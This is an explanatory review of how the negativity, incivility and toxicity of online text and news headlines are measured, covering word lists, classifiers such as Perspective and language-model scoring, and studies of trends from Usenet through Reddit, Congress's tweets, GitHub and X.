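# How the emotional tone of web text has changed over the decades, and how well it can be measured

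## What is measured when text is called negative, uncivil or toxic?

The emotional tone of a text is how positive, angry, rude or hateful it is. Computer scientists began to estimate it automatically around the turn of the century, at first to tell favourable customer reviews from unfavourable ones, as Mohammad recounts in *Sentiment Analysis* (2020). Researchers have since applied the same methods to newspapers, books and online discussions, some of them going back decades. Many people believe that writing on the internet has grown angrier and ruder in that time. Whether the evidence supports this depends a good deal on which quality a study measures.

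A pretraining corpus is the large body of text on which developers train a language model before they teach it to act as an assistant. Its tone might matter because the model learns from that text how people write, including when they are being unpleasant.

Four invented texts show how far the qualities can come apart.

| Text | Positive or negative? | Rude? | Attacks a group? |
|---|---|---|---|
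| "Our mother died on Tuesday. We miss her terribly." | Very negative | No | No |
| "You lucky bastard, you got the tickets!" | Positive | Only in its wording | No |
| "You are an idiot and you always were." | Negative | Yes | No |
| "I wish them well, but people of that race are unsuited to positions of trust." | Mild on the surface | No | Yes |

### Sentiment and emotion

The first column of answers concerns sentiment, which psychologists call valence. It is how positive or negative a text is, whether or not it attacks anyone. The death notice is about as negative as a text can be. News is harder to classify. Mohammad's example is a speaker who says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. The event is terrible, but the speaker may be a newsreader reporting it, so whoever builds the tool has to decide beforehand whether such a sentence counts as negative or neutral.

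Negative text can express sadness, anger, fear or disgust. Researchers call these discrete emotions, and most tools that score them use a short list of "basic" emotions associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, although other psychologists dispute that such emotions are universal. Mohammad gives the example of "death" and "shout", which are both negative, but "death" is associated with sadness and "shout" with anger. A rise in negative sentiment could therefore reflect more sadness or more anger. Some studies discard these distinctions for practical reasons. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) combined sadness, anger, disgust and fear into a single "negative" label to put a range of tools on one scale.

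The difference matters for claims that the press has become angrier. *Bad News or Mad News* applied four word lists, one for general negativity and three for fear and anger, to about 55,000 front-page stories, and found that fear and anger were distinct. Negativity tracked anger more closely than it tracked fear, but this may not show that front pages were angry, because the link seems to have come from a small number of foreign-policy words on the anger lists.

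### Incivility, hate speech and toxicity

Incivility means breaches of the norms of polite discussion, such as insults, name-calling and vulgarity. Syrjämäki, Ilves and colleagues (2024), in *Online disinhibition mediates the relationship between emotion regulation difficulties and uncivil communication*, point out that a remark too rude for a news site's comment section may be acceptable in a private chat, and that two people can disagree about the same remark. A program that counts swear words would record an offence even when a friend swears in a message and the recipient doesn't mind.

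Hate speech has no universally accepted legal definition, as *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) notes, but the United Nations' working definition covers attacks and pejorative language aimed at a person or group because of their identity. An insult to one individual, such as the "idiot" in the table, usually falls outside it. Hate speech can also be politely worded. *SMARTER* (2025) includes a dataset definition of "implicit hate" as coded or indirect language that disparages people for characteristics such as race or gender.

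Rudeness and prejudice don't always occur together. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge 2,030 memes separately for uncivil tone and for intolerant content, which includes hate speech and other attacks on pluralism. Half the memes were neither, 31% were both, 13% were only uncivil and 6% were only intolerant, so roughly one in six intolerant memes was civil in tone. The memes came from a benchmark built to test hate detection, so these percentages are a poor guide to how common such material is on the web.

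Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022), in *It's Not Just Hate*, found a similar separation in roughly 40,000 tweets about immigration. They divided incivility into profanity, insults, outrage and character assassination, and they divided intolerance into discrimination and hostility. Two existing hate-speech classifiers identified discrimination well but missed most of the incivility, so they would be poor measures of rudeness.

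Toxicity is a looser term, and its usual meaning comes from the Perspective API, an online service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built to score text for software developers and researchers. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (Blumer and Kleinberg, 2024) reports that Jigsaw chose the word because the people who rated its training comments agreed more about what was "toxic" than they did about the other terms it tried.

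Researchers often use a toxicity score to measure incivility, as *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) does. This is reasonable for insults and swearing, but less so for calmly worded prejudice, because toxicity is defined by how readers react. Plainly racist or sexist comments can therefore get low or middling scores. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), five people rated each comment, and 39% of the comments came out as "slightly" or "moderately" toxic. One of these read "Kids with hoodies are going to be our future criminals", and another argued that women should not be responsible for hiring.

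### How a text gets its number

The oldest of the three kinds of tool is the word list. Dodds, Harris and colleagues built a well-known one for *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network* (2011). They merged the 5,000 most frequent words from each of four sources (Twitter, Google Books, song lyrics and the *New York Times*) into a list of 10,222. They then paid online workers to rate how each word made them feel, from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy), and averaged 50 ratings per word. "Laughter" scored 8.50, "the" 4.98, "funeral" 2.10 and "terrorist" 1.30. A text's score is the average rating of its listed words, with each word counted every time it occurs.

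Suppose the only listed words in a condolence note are "love", which appears twice, and "funeral", which appears once. "Funeral" is rated 2.10. *A Sentiment Analysis of Breast Cancer Treatment Experiences and Healthcare Perceptions* (2018), which used the same list, reports a rating of 8.42 for "love". The note scores (2 × 8.42 + 2.10) ÷ 3, or 6.3, well on the happy side of the midpoint of 5. In real text, words like "the" and "of" would pull every score towards 5, so Dodds and colleagues leave out words rated close to 5.

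Word lists take little computation, and anyone can trace a change in the average to the words that caused it. They suit very large bodies of text, where odd cases may cancel out. They are crude on a single sentence because they ignore word order and context. In Mohammad's examples, a word list would count the "good" in "not good" as positive, and would count "hugged" as affectionate in a sentence about a pipeline that hugged a state border.

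A trained classifier learns from whole texts that people have already judged. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains that, for Perspective, three to ten crowdworkers marked each comment as toxic or not. The proportion who marked it toxic became the label, so six votes out of ten gave 0.6. Training adjusts a neural network until its outputs are close to the labels, and the network can then score comments that nobody has rated. The toxicity score estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely readers are to find the text toxic. Most readers would probably object to a comment that scores 0.8, but it isn't necessarily twice as nasty as one that scores 0.4.

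Classifiers take account of context, and newer ones cope better with evasive spelling. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of Perspective that processes text character by character, and tests it on disguised words and emoji-based hate, among other things. But every score depends on the judgments of particular raters at a particular time. Emotion classifiers work in the same way, but give a score for each emotion and are noisier. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a dataset of online posts about social groups, stores the output of three emotion classifiers rather than relying on one.

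The newest method is to give a general-purpose language model a written description of the scale and have it score each text. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (Törnberg and Chueri, 2025) applied this method to about 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored each tweet from 0 (civil) to 3 (extremely uncivil). The model received only the tweet's text, so that a party's reputation could not affect the score.

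To check the model, four people who did not know its scores coded 1,195 of the tweets. Törnberg and Chueri report agreement as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa between the model and the human coders was 0.80 after the sample was reweighted to resemble the full set of tweets, and 0.77 between the two main human coders. Of the tweets the model flagged as severely uncivil (a score of 2 or 3), 84% were also severe by the human coding, but the model missed about a third of the tweets that humans coded as severe.

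Results are weaker on other tasks. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) looked for six mechanisms of hostility between groups. The best model reached an average kappa of 0.59, and the human annotators reached only 0.64 before they discussed their disagreements. When annotators disagree this much, it is hard to say which labels a tool should produce.

### Mean scores and toxic shares

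To make a claim about a whole year, researchers have to reduce millions of scores to one figure. They can use the mean score or the toxic share, which is the fraction of texts whose toxicity score exceeds a chosen threshold. Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, set the threshold at 0.6. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) used a different classifier and, after checking posts by hand, a threshold of 0.82. At that threshold, 0.8% of American legislators' tweets were classified as uncivil.

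The mean score and the toxic share can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical sample of 100 comments, 95 score 0.1 and five score 0.9. The mean is 0.14 and the toxic share, at a threshold of 0.6, is 5%. The next year, 97 comments score 0.2 and three score 0.9, so the mean rises to 0.22 and the toxic share falls to 3%. Ordinary conversation has become a little sharper while outright abuse has become rarer, so a journalist could report either a rise or a fall in toxicity.

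The threshold for counting text as uncivil also changes the size of the measured trend. In Törnberg and Chueri's data, the share of severely uncivil tweets more than doubled between 2017 and 2021–22, from about 2.7% to 5.8%. In the same set of tweets, the share with any incivility rose by less than a third, from 17.9% to 23.5%.

### Which clock?

"Toxicity rises over time" can refer to several kinds of time. One is calendar time, in which toxicity changes from week to week or year to year. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) found that toxic comments made up between 0.75% and 1.05% of all comments on the discussion site Reddit in any given week, and that this proportion rose slowly over the study period.

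To measure change within conversations, Avalle and colleagues cut long threads into equal slices and found that the share of toxic comments stayed mostly level from the first slice to the last. They also found that long threads are more toxic than short ones, but this compares different threads, so it doesn't show that conversations become more toxic as they go on.

Toxicity can also change over a user's time on a site. Blumer and Kleinberg followed a random sample of a million Reddit users. Those who began commenting before about 2013 tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed, while those who began later tended to become more toxic.

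Neither pattern tells us how tone changed over calendar time. Comments on a site can become ruder on average even as each member grows milder, if newcomers keep arriving ruder than the people already there. Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, found a similar effect in the length of Reddit comments. Between 2008 and 2014 the average comment became about 14% shorter. Yet users who had joined in 2008 wrote comments about 16% longer by the end, and comments also grew longer within each group that joined from 2009 to 2013. Later joiners wrote shorter comments from the start, and there were far more of them.

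### When the mix changes

The arithmetic behind that result applies to any average taken over several sources, whether the sources are websites, newspapers or groups of users:

**Year's average = sum, over all sources, of (the source's share of the texts × the source's own average)**

Suppose that 1% of comments in one community are toxic every year, and 7% in another. If the first community supplies 80% of all comments and the second 20%, the total toxic share is 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 7% = 2.2%. If the second community later grows until it supplies 60% of all comments, the total becomes 0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 7% = 4.6%. The total toxic share has more than doubled, although the rate within each community has stayed the same.

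The average tone of web text can change because the mix of sources changes, even if no source changes its tone. This is called a composition effect. Within-source change occurs when the same outlet, community or group of writers changes its tone. Communities differ so widely in tone that a different mix can change the average a great deal. Among the datasets that Avalle and colleagues scored, the toxic share ran from 1% in Reddit discussions of science to 19% in news and politics on Voat, an unmoderated platform.

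A composition effect is a real change in what readers see. Someone who reads a random comment in the later year is twice as likely to find a toxic one. But this is not evidence that people in the same places have become nastier, which complaints about the internet often imply. To test for that, a researcher can follow a constant panel, a fixed set of sources observed through the whole period, and give each source the same weight every year.

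Törnberg and Chueri applied the formula by first holding each party family's share of tweets at its 2017 level while letting its rate of severe incivility vary, then holding the rates fixed while letting the shares vary. On average, about 87% of the rise since 2017 came from party families becoming more uncivil, and about 13% from the changing mix. Because a party family is a mixture of parties, they repeated the analysis party by party and reached the same conclusion. But a party is also a mixture of politicians, and a forum is a mixture of users who come and go, so a "within-source" change at one level may be a composition effect at the next level down. Deleted or unarchived text can also alter both the shares and the averages before anyone measures them.

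## Have online discussions become more hostile since the days of Usenet?

Usenet, which dates from 1979, was a network of discussion groups with no central owner or common rules. The one large comparison that includes both Usenet and the big social media sites found that users wrote toxic messages about equally often on each. This counts against the idea that online discussion used to be much kinder. But none of the main studies follows a single community from the Usenet years to the present. Studies that follow the same population for a shorter time mostly find a rise in hostility, and the strongest evidence comes from politicians on Twitter.

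### Eight platforms and 34 years

Avalle and colleagues assembled about 500 million comments from eight platforms. The earliest was posted on Usenet in February 1989 and the latest on Twitter in January 2023. They counted a comment as toxic if its Perspective score was above 0.6 and published the share of toxic comments in each of 25 datasets, most of which cover one topic on one platform.

| Platform | Years covered | Toxic share, from lowest to highest dataset |
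|---|---|---|
| Usenet | 1989–2005 | 5–9% |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | 4–7% |
| Facebook | 2009–2017 | 4–6% |
| Twitter | 2010–2023 | 7–8% |
| Voat | 2013–2020 | 10–19% |
| Gab | 2016–2018 | 13% |
| Telegram | 2017–2022 | 2–12% |
| Reddit | 2018–2022 | 1–9% |

Toxicity depends more on the platform than on the period. In discussions of news, the toxic share was 9% on Usenet and Reddit, 7% on Twitter and YouTube, 6% on Facebook, 2% on Telegram and 19% on Voat. Someone who compared Usenet with Facebook would conclude that arguments about the news had become a third less toxic, but a comparison with Voat would lead them to conclude that toxicity had doubled.

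An average of all the comments pooled together would mostly describe Facebook between 2009 and 2016, because comments on news organisations' Facebook pages make up about three quarters of the total and Usenet accounts for just over 1%.

The study tested whether longer threads had a higher share of toxic comments, although it is often cited as evidence that toxicity has not risen. Longer threads were more toxic in nearly every dataset, old and new, and the pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers shuffled the toxic labels at random among the comments. Usenet's politics groups were the only place where longer threads were less toxic.

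They also measured how many different people were still taking part as a thread went on. The number fell almost everywhere, at much the same rate in toxic threads as in others. This suggests that rude comments don't usually drive participants away, although the data don't cover people who read a thread and decided not to join.

These are the "persistent patterns" of the study's title. They describe how a conversation unfolds, so they could all hold on a platform where the share of toxic content had tripled in a year. The article describes no test of whether toxicity rose or fell over the years.

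Press coverage went further. *Actually, the internet's always been this bad*, an article in the newsletter Links I Would Gchat You, said that people are no nastier to each other online now than they were thirty years ago. It quoted one of the researchers, Walter Quattrociocchi, who said that toxicity had been "relatively consistent over time". The evidence for this is that the toxic shares in the table above are similar.

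That similarity is only rough evidence. The Usenet data end on 31 December 2005 and no other dataset begins until February 2006, so every comparison between old and new is also a comparison between platforms with different users, topics and moderation. Reddit's main science forum, for example, has more than 1,000 volunteer moderators who remove offensive comments, which is probably one reason its toxic share is only 1%.

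The classifier may also be less accurate on older comments. Perspective was trained mainly on recent text, and Avalle and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss expressions that were common in the 1990s. To see whether this mattered, they relabelled a random fraction of the non-toxic Usenet comments as toxic and measured the effect of thread length again, repeating this 500 times for each error rate. Small error rates made little difference in three of the four Usenet datasets. But this check tested the link between thread length and toxicity and did not measure how toxic Usenet was. If the classifier missed some old insults, the true share of toxic comments was higher than 5–9%.

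The comparison is therefore good evidence against a very large change, such as a tenfold rise in toxicity since the 1990s, but it can't rule out a rise from 5% to 8% on a typical platform, which many users would probably notice.

### Change over a user's time on a site

Blumer and Kleinberg followed individual accounts, so a change of platform could not affect their results. Their Reddit data contain about 124 million comments by a million users who began commenting between 2009 and 2022. They also used about 123 million edits to Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles.

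They grouped users by the year of their first comment and by how much they wrote in total. For each group they plotted average toxicity from the first comment onwards and fitted a trend line. On Reddit the lines slope downwards for users who started before about 2013 and upwards for those who started later. The Wikipedia data show a similar reversal at about the same time, but only among editors who made relatively few edits.

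Blumer and Kleinberg also checked this without a classifier, using Reddit's voting system. Readers can vote each comment up or down, and every comment starts with a score of 1. The researchers counted a comment as downvoted if its score was 0 or lower, then calculated the percentage of each group's comments that were downvoted. The same reversal appeared, but about two years later, in 2015.

Downvotes are a useful check because they came from Reddit's own readers, whereas Perspective applies one recent standard to every year. Other measures based on votes, such as how evenly readers were split over a comment, did not show the reversal, so it is not a pattern common to all statistics about Reddit users. But downvotes are a loose measure of hostility. Reddit asks people to vote on whether a comment contributes to the conversation, and some downvote opinions they dislike. Users who joined after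 2015 may have met more disagreement the longer they stayed, without becoming more hostile themselves.

The reversal doesn't show that Reddit as a whole grew kinder until 2013 and harsher afterwards. The site's average could stay level while every user became more toxic, if milder newcomers replaced longtime users who left.

To work out the site-wide trend, a researcher would also need to know how toxic each year's newcomers were when they arrived and how much each group wrote. If neither changed, a switch from falling to rising toxicity within the groups would raise the site's average. The result therefore suggests a site-wide rise after 2013 but doesn't measure one.

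How much each group of users writes could greatly affect a site's overall toxicity. The most active users were the most toxic on Reddit but the least toxic on Wikipedia, and on both sites these differences were present from users' first comments. If Reddit's most active users wrote a larger share of its comments, the site would become more toxic even if no individual user did.

A group's average toxicity can rise even when most of its members show no such trend. *Dynamics of toxic behavior in the Covid-19 vaccination debate* (2023), which covers a shorter period, tracked the average daily toxicity of supporters and opponents of vaccination. The average rose in both camps, and faster among supporters. But about 86% of users showed no individual trend, while 10% became more toxic and 4% became less so. Some of the 86% may have posted too little for a trend to show, but the rising averages don't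 establish that the typical participant was getting angrier.

### Politicians and the public on Twitter

A trend over calendar time is easier to measure in a population with a known membership, such as the US Congress. In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (2022), Frimer, Aujla and colleagues collected tweets from 841 of the 1,003 people who served in Congress between 2009 and 2019. They left out retweets and scored the remaining 1.3 million tweets with Perspective, on a scale from 0 to 100 rather than 0 to 1. The mean score rose from 11.8 in 2009 to 14.5 in 2019, a 23% increase.

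Most of the tweets were still mild. For comparison, a 2009 tweet that accused a congressman of going "AWOL" and having the worst attendance record in his state's delegation scored 45. The tweets also became less negative overall during the same years, even though they became less civil.

Part of the rise could have come from ruder politicians replacing politer ones. Frimer and colleagues first fitted a line through all the tweets and found a rise of 0.33 points a year. They then gave each politician a separate baseline, which compared politicians with their own earlier tweets, so that a ruder newcomer would not count as a rise. The slope fell to between 0.23 and 0.25 points a year, depending on the model, or roughly 70% to 76% of the original.

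The separate baselines also help with missing data. Twitter let researchers download only the latest 3,240 tweets from each account, so the early tweets of the most active politicians are missing. These politicians were slightly ruder than the rest, so without separate baselines, 2009 and 2010 would look more polite than they were and the rise would look too steep.

The rise occurred in both parties and both chambers, and was largest among liberal Democrats, mostly because of how they responded to President Trump. Trump's tweets averaged 18.8 in 2017 and 23.0 in 2019, compared with a steady 13.4 for President Obama.

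Frimer and colleagues also scored about a million tweets by ordinary Americans, roughly 100,000 from each year. These were ruder than the politicians' tweets, with mean rudeness scores of 21.1 in 2009 and 27.0 in 2019. That 28% rise compares only the first year with the last. A straight line fitted to all the tweets rises by just 0.167 points a year, or about 1.7 points over the decade rather than 5.9. The scores can't have climbed steadily, and a different start or end year might give a much smaller increase. The researchers also drew a new sample of tweets each year, so we can't tell whether existing users became ruder or the newer users were ruder to begin with.

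#### Did likes and retweets encourage it?

Frimer and colleagues argue that politicians became ruder on Twitter partly because rude tweets earned them more retweets and likes. In their model, a tweet that scored 100 for incivility would receive about ten times as many retweets and eight times as many likes as one that scored 0. The ratio for retweets grew from about 2 in 2009 to nearly 15 in 2019, and the ratio for likes grew from 1.3 to almost 8. Hardly any tweets score close to 100, so these ratios overstate the benefit of ordinary rudeness.

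The researchers then took 50 consecutive tweets from each politician and measured how strongly likes or retweets increased with incivility. The stronger this link was, the more uncivil the politician's next 50 tweets tended to be, even after allowing for the incivility of the first 50. This is consistent with politicians learning from the response, but it could have other causes, such as a scandal that made followers keener to share angry tweets and also made the politician angrier over the following weeks.

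When people outside Twitter rated a selection of the tweets, they tended to disapprove of the ones with many likes. Frimer and colleagues suggest that this happened because retweets spread uncivil tweets to far more people, so those tweets could collect more likes even if a smaller fraction of their readers liked them. Readers' exposure to rude tweets may therefore have grown faster than rudeness itself, which could help explain why so many people believe the internet has declined.

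Outside social media, incivility was flat or falling in congressional floor speeches from 1995 to 2020 and in presidential debates from 1976 to 2016. American politicians therefore do not seem to have become ruder everywhere. This fits the argument that Twitter encouraged them to be rude, although speeches and debates have rules that tweets do not.

#### Other countries

Törnberg and Chueri measured a rise in severe incivility in 26 countries, so the change was not limited to the United States. They measured the trend with GPT-4.1 rather than Perspective, because Google retrains Perspective without saying when. They still found the rise when they replaced GPT-4.1 with an openly available classifier.

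Nationalist and radical-right parties were the most uncivil throughout. The share of their tweets that were severely uncivil rose from 10.1% in 2017 to a peak of 15.8% in 2020, then fell to 12.7%. Other parties started much lower and rose more steadily, from 0.9% to 4.4% among conservatives and from 2.6% to 5.6% among social democrats.

The trend varied between countries. The share rose by 4.7 percentage points in both Spain and Australia, barely changed in Austria, and fell by 4.7 points in Greece. The Greek decline may reflect the collapse of Golden Dawn, a far-right party whose leaders were convicted in 2020 of running a criminal organisation.

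### Shorter series from Reddit, GitHub and X

Gradual change is hard to see in a short series. Frimer and colleagues note that an earlier two-year study of politicians' tweets found no overall trend. At the rate they measured in Congress, the average score would have changed by less than one point out of 100 in that time. Short series are better for showing how tone responds to events.

*Measuring Offensive Speech in Online Political Discourse* (2017) found that offensive comments became more common in Reddit's political forums during the 2016 US presidential campaign, but not in its non-political forums. They were still common in the political forums three months after the vote. *Online Political Discourse in the Trump Era* (2017) dated the start of the increase to July 2016, around the time of the party conventions. By May 2017, about 10% of comments in the political forums were offensive,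 a rate nearly 30% higher than in the non-political ones. A study of only the political forums would have found a rise that did not occur across much of Reddit.

*Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* covers the whole site, except adult forums and non-English comments, from January 2020 to June 2021. The weekly share of toxic comments rose slightly, with four spikes. Three followed the murder of George Floyd, the attack on the US Capitol and the surge in GameStop's share price. The fourth came from an automated campaign against a bot meant to encourage kinder language.

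The toxic share in that study was only about 0.8%, much lower than most of the figures from Avalle and colleagues. This is partly because the study used Perspective's stricter "severe toxicity" score and counted only comments above 0.8, from accounts that had posted at least one comment above 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same accounts would have had more than four times as many toxic comments. The trend may also partly reflect the period covered, which starts just before the pandemic and ends a few months after the Capitol attack. Like other studies of Reddit, the study relies on an unofficial archive that has gaps.

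Some non-political communities have changed too. *Are Online Sports Fan Communities Becoming More Offensive?* (2025) studied r/PremierLeague, a Reddit forum for fans of English football. On average, its classifier labelled 4.5% of comments as offensive and 1.7% as hate speech, and both shares rose in recent years. The subjects that provoked toxic comments were mostly about football in the early years, but racism became a regular source of conflict from 2019 onwards. Some of the increase may therefore have come from a change in what the fans were discussing.

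#### GitHub

GitHub is a site where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, labelled 124,757 conversations from 340 projects between January 2024 and January 2025. A small language model classified each conversation, a second program picked out the 1.5% most likely to be misclassified, and the researchers checked those by hand. They counted 946 toxic conversations, or 0.76%.

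The monthly rate ranged from 0.62% to 1.08%, and three of the last four months were above 1%. With about 9,600 conversations in an average month, chance would usually move the rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, so these peaks are probably real. But thirteen months is too short to tell whether they are the start of a trend.

An earlier study by Raman and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, examined 1.7 million GitHub conversations from 2012 to 2018. It found that about 0.6% were toxic and that the rate was falling. Rahman and colleagues warn against combining the two studies to claim that GitHub's long decline had reversed, because they used different projects and different ways of detecting toxicity. The fall between 2012 and 2018 still shows that hostility didn't increase everywhere during the decade when Congress became ruder on Twitter.

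#### X after its sale

Tone can also change suddenly. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) studied hate speech on the platform from January 2022 to June 2023. They collected English-language posts that contained slurs from a fixed list, then used Perspective to remove those with low toxicity scores or sexual content. Of 100 sampled posts that passed this filter, 91 were clearly harmful.

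The weekly number of hateful posts on Twitter was about 50% higher after Elon Musk bought the company than in the months before. Overall activity rose by only 8%, so hateful posts as a share of all posts rose by nearly 40%. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, compared with 4% for posts in general. The increase began just before Musk took over, and Hickey and colleagues do not attribute it to any particular policy. It lasted at least seven months, which suggests it was more than a brief reaction to the sale.

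### How all of these results can be true

| Study | Years | Population | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalle and colleagues | 1989–2023 | Commenters on eight platforms | Share of comments scoring above 0.6 | No test over time; Usenet similar to later mainstream sites |
| Blumer and Kleinberg | 2009–2022 on Reddit | Reddit users and Wikipedia editors | Severe toxicity; downvotes on Reddit | Users grew milder before about 2013, harsher after |
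| Frimer and colleagues | 2009–2019 | Members of Congress | Mean toxicity score | Up |
| Frimer and colleagues | 2009–2019 | Ordinary US Twitter users | Mean toxicity score | Up, but unevenly |
| Raman and colleagues | 2012–2018 | GitHub users | Share of conversations | Down |
| *Measuring Offensive Speech in Online Political Discourse* | 2016 campaign | Reddit users | Share of offensive comments | Up in political forums only |
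| Törnberg and Chueri | 2017–2022 | Politicians in 26 countries | Share of severely uncivil tweets | Up |
| *Are Online Sports Fan Communities Becoming More Offensive?* | Recent years, to 2022 | Football fans on Reddit | Share offensive or hateful | Up |
| *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* | 2020–2021 | Reddit users | Weekly toxic share | Slightly up |
| Hickey and colleagues | 2022–2023 | Users of X | Number of hateful posts | Up |
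| Rahman and colleagues | 2024–2025 | GitHub users | Share of conversations | Slightly up |

The rises in the table all begin in 2009 or later, so they don't conflict with the finding that Usenet was about as toxic as the sites that came after it. Online discussion may have been hostile in the 1990s, become milder as more people and stricter moderators arrived, and then become more hostile again. Alternatively, the level of hostility may have stayed the same until 2009. No series in the table can show which happened, because none follows the same population from Usenet to social media.

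Hostility can also rise on every platform while the average across platforms stays the same. For example, if two sites each have half of all comments, and 8% of comments are toxic on one and 3% on the other, the overall share is 5.5%. If those rates rise to 9% and 4% over ten years, but people move to the milder site until it has 70% of all comments, the overall share is still 5.5% (0.30 × 9% + 0.70 × 4%). People who stayed on either site would be right that it had become ruder, even though the share of toxic comments across both sites had not changed.

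Finally, the studies with the clearest rises in hostility cover unusual groups. Politicians write a tiny fraction of what appears online, and they have reasons to attack one another that most people don't. Researchers may also be more likely to study a community when it seems to be getting worse, as X seemed to be after its sale. Counting the "up" results in the table would therefore exaggerate how widespread the change has been. The sample of ordinary Twitter users is the closest thing to a long series on the general public, and it showed a small, uneven rise.

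## Have news headlines become more negative?

Headlines are easier to follow over time than comments, because many outlets have published them for decades. Headlines in large English-language outlets have become more negative since 2000, and new outlets joining the samples can't fully explain the change. The evidence that headlines have become angrier is weaker. Data series that begin before 2000 give conflicting results on whether the press as a whole has become gloomier.

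### Headlines in 47 American outlets

*Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* (Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt, 2022) covers more than 23 million headlines from 2000 to 2019, drawn from 47 news outlets popular in the United States. One neural network labelled each headline positive or negative. A second labelled it with an emotion (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise) or as neutral.

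| Label | Change in share of headlines, 2000 to 2019 |
|---|---|
| Fear | +150% |
| Anger | +104% |
| Sadness | +54% |
| Disgust | +29% |
| Neutral | −30% |

Joyful headlines became more common until 2010 and then less common. The table shows each label's percentage change from its share of headlines in 2000, so a 104% rise in anger could be from 2% of headlines to about 4%, or from 10% to about 20%.

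Rozado and colleagues also report that average sentiment fell by 314%. This percentage is not very informative because the average started close to zero, and dividing even a modest fall by a tiny starting value can give a huge percentage. The online magazine Big Think describes the average as slightly positive in 2000 and negative from 2010, with a sharp drop in 2013.

Suppose that each positive headline counts as +1 and each negative one as −1. An average of 0.05 then means that 47.5% of headlines are negative. If the average falls by 314%, it reaches 0.05 − (3.14 × 0.05), or −0.107, which means that about 55% are negative. Other starting values give very different results for the same percentage fall:

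| Average in 2000 | Average in 2019 | Change in average | Negative headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.021 | −314% | 49.5% → 51.1% |
| 0.05 | −0.107 | −314% | 47.5% → 55.4% |
| 0.20 | −0.428 | −314% | 40.0% → 71.4% |

The evidence establishes the direction of the trend much more reliably than its size. Average headline sentiment fell fairly steadily, and a second sentiment model gave very similar results. The decline seems to have steepened after 2010, although Rozado and colleagues warn that twenty yearly averages are too few to be confident about the timing.

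Headlines can become more negative without becoming more hostile. As Rozado and colleagues point out, a headline that calls a prime minister selfish and one that reports a prime minister being defamed both count as negative. The trend could reflect more criticism, more stories about people suffering, or both.

### Following the same 18 outlets

The study includes more outlets in its later years, partly because some, such as Breitbart and the Huffington Post, did not exist in 2000. The decline in sentiment could therefore come from the changing mix of outlets. To test this, Rozado and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the 18 outlets with at least 100 headlines in every year, a total of 12.5 million headlines. Sentiment still declined, and the emotions followed very similar trends. The emotion trends also held in the 12 outlets with more than 2,000 headlines a year and in the six with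 more than 10,000. New outlets therefore can't account for the whole change, but they may account for some of the decline among right-leaning outlets, which was milder in the 18-outlet analysis.

The panel does not control for changes in the mix of articles each outlet publishes, such as more opinion columns or more coverage of national politics than in 2000.

The choice of outlets may also affect the measured trend. Rozado and colleagues took their 47 outlets from a 2019 chart of popular American media, so the sample leaves out newspapers that had closed or lost most of their readers by then. If negative headlines helped some outlets become popular, the trend among popular outlets would overstate the trend across the press.

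At least some less prominent newspapers moved the other way. *A Negative Lens* examined front-page articles published between 2000 and 2019 in 12 local and three national American newspapers. The local papers were more positive than the national ones, especially those with small circulations, and they became more positive over time. A reader who switched from a local paper to a national one during those years would have seen more negative news, even if neither paper had changed.

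### Can a large sample rescue a weak classifier?

Rozado and colleagues checked both of their classifiers against people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

| | Sentiment | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines in the check | 1,120 | 5,353 |
| Model matched the human label | 75% | 39% |
| Human raters agreed with one another | 80% | 36% |
| Expected from random guessing | 50% | 14% |

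The sentiment model did nearly as well as people could. The emotion model did too, but only because the human raters often disagreed with each other. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.16 both between raters and between the model and the human labels. The model recognised surprise no better than chance, so Rozado and colleagues dropped that category.

Rozado and colleagues argue that errors on single headlines matter little once the results are averaged over a year. They tested this by inventing trends, adding errors at the rates they had measured for the model, and checking whether the yearly averages recovered the trends. With 100 headlines a year, the averages did not recover them. With 2,000, the averages roughly followed the trends for most emotions, and with 10,000 or more, they followed them moderately to very well for every emotion except surprise. The real dataset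 has more than 300,000 headlines for the year 2000 and over a million for every year since 2009.

This argument works if the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rate every year. A classifier might recognise 40% of angry headlines and wrongly label 10% of all other headlines as angry. If 5% of 100,000 headlines are angry, it correctly labels 2,000 as angry and wrongly labels another 9,500, so the measured share is 11.5%. If the true share doubles to 10%, the measured share rises only to 13%. The classifier detects the increase but greatly understates it.

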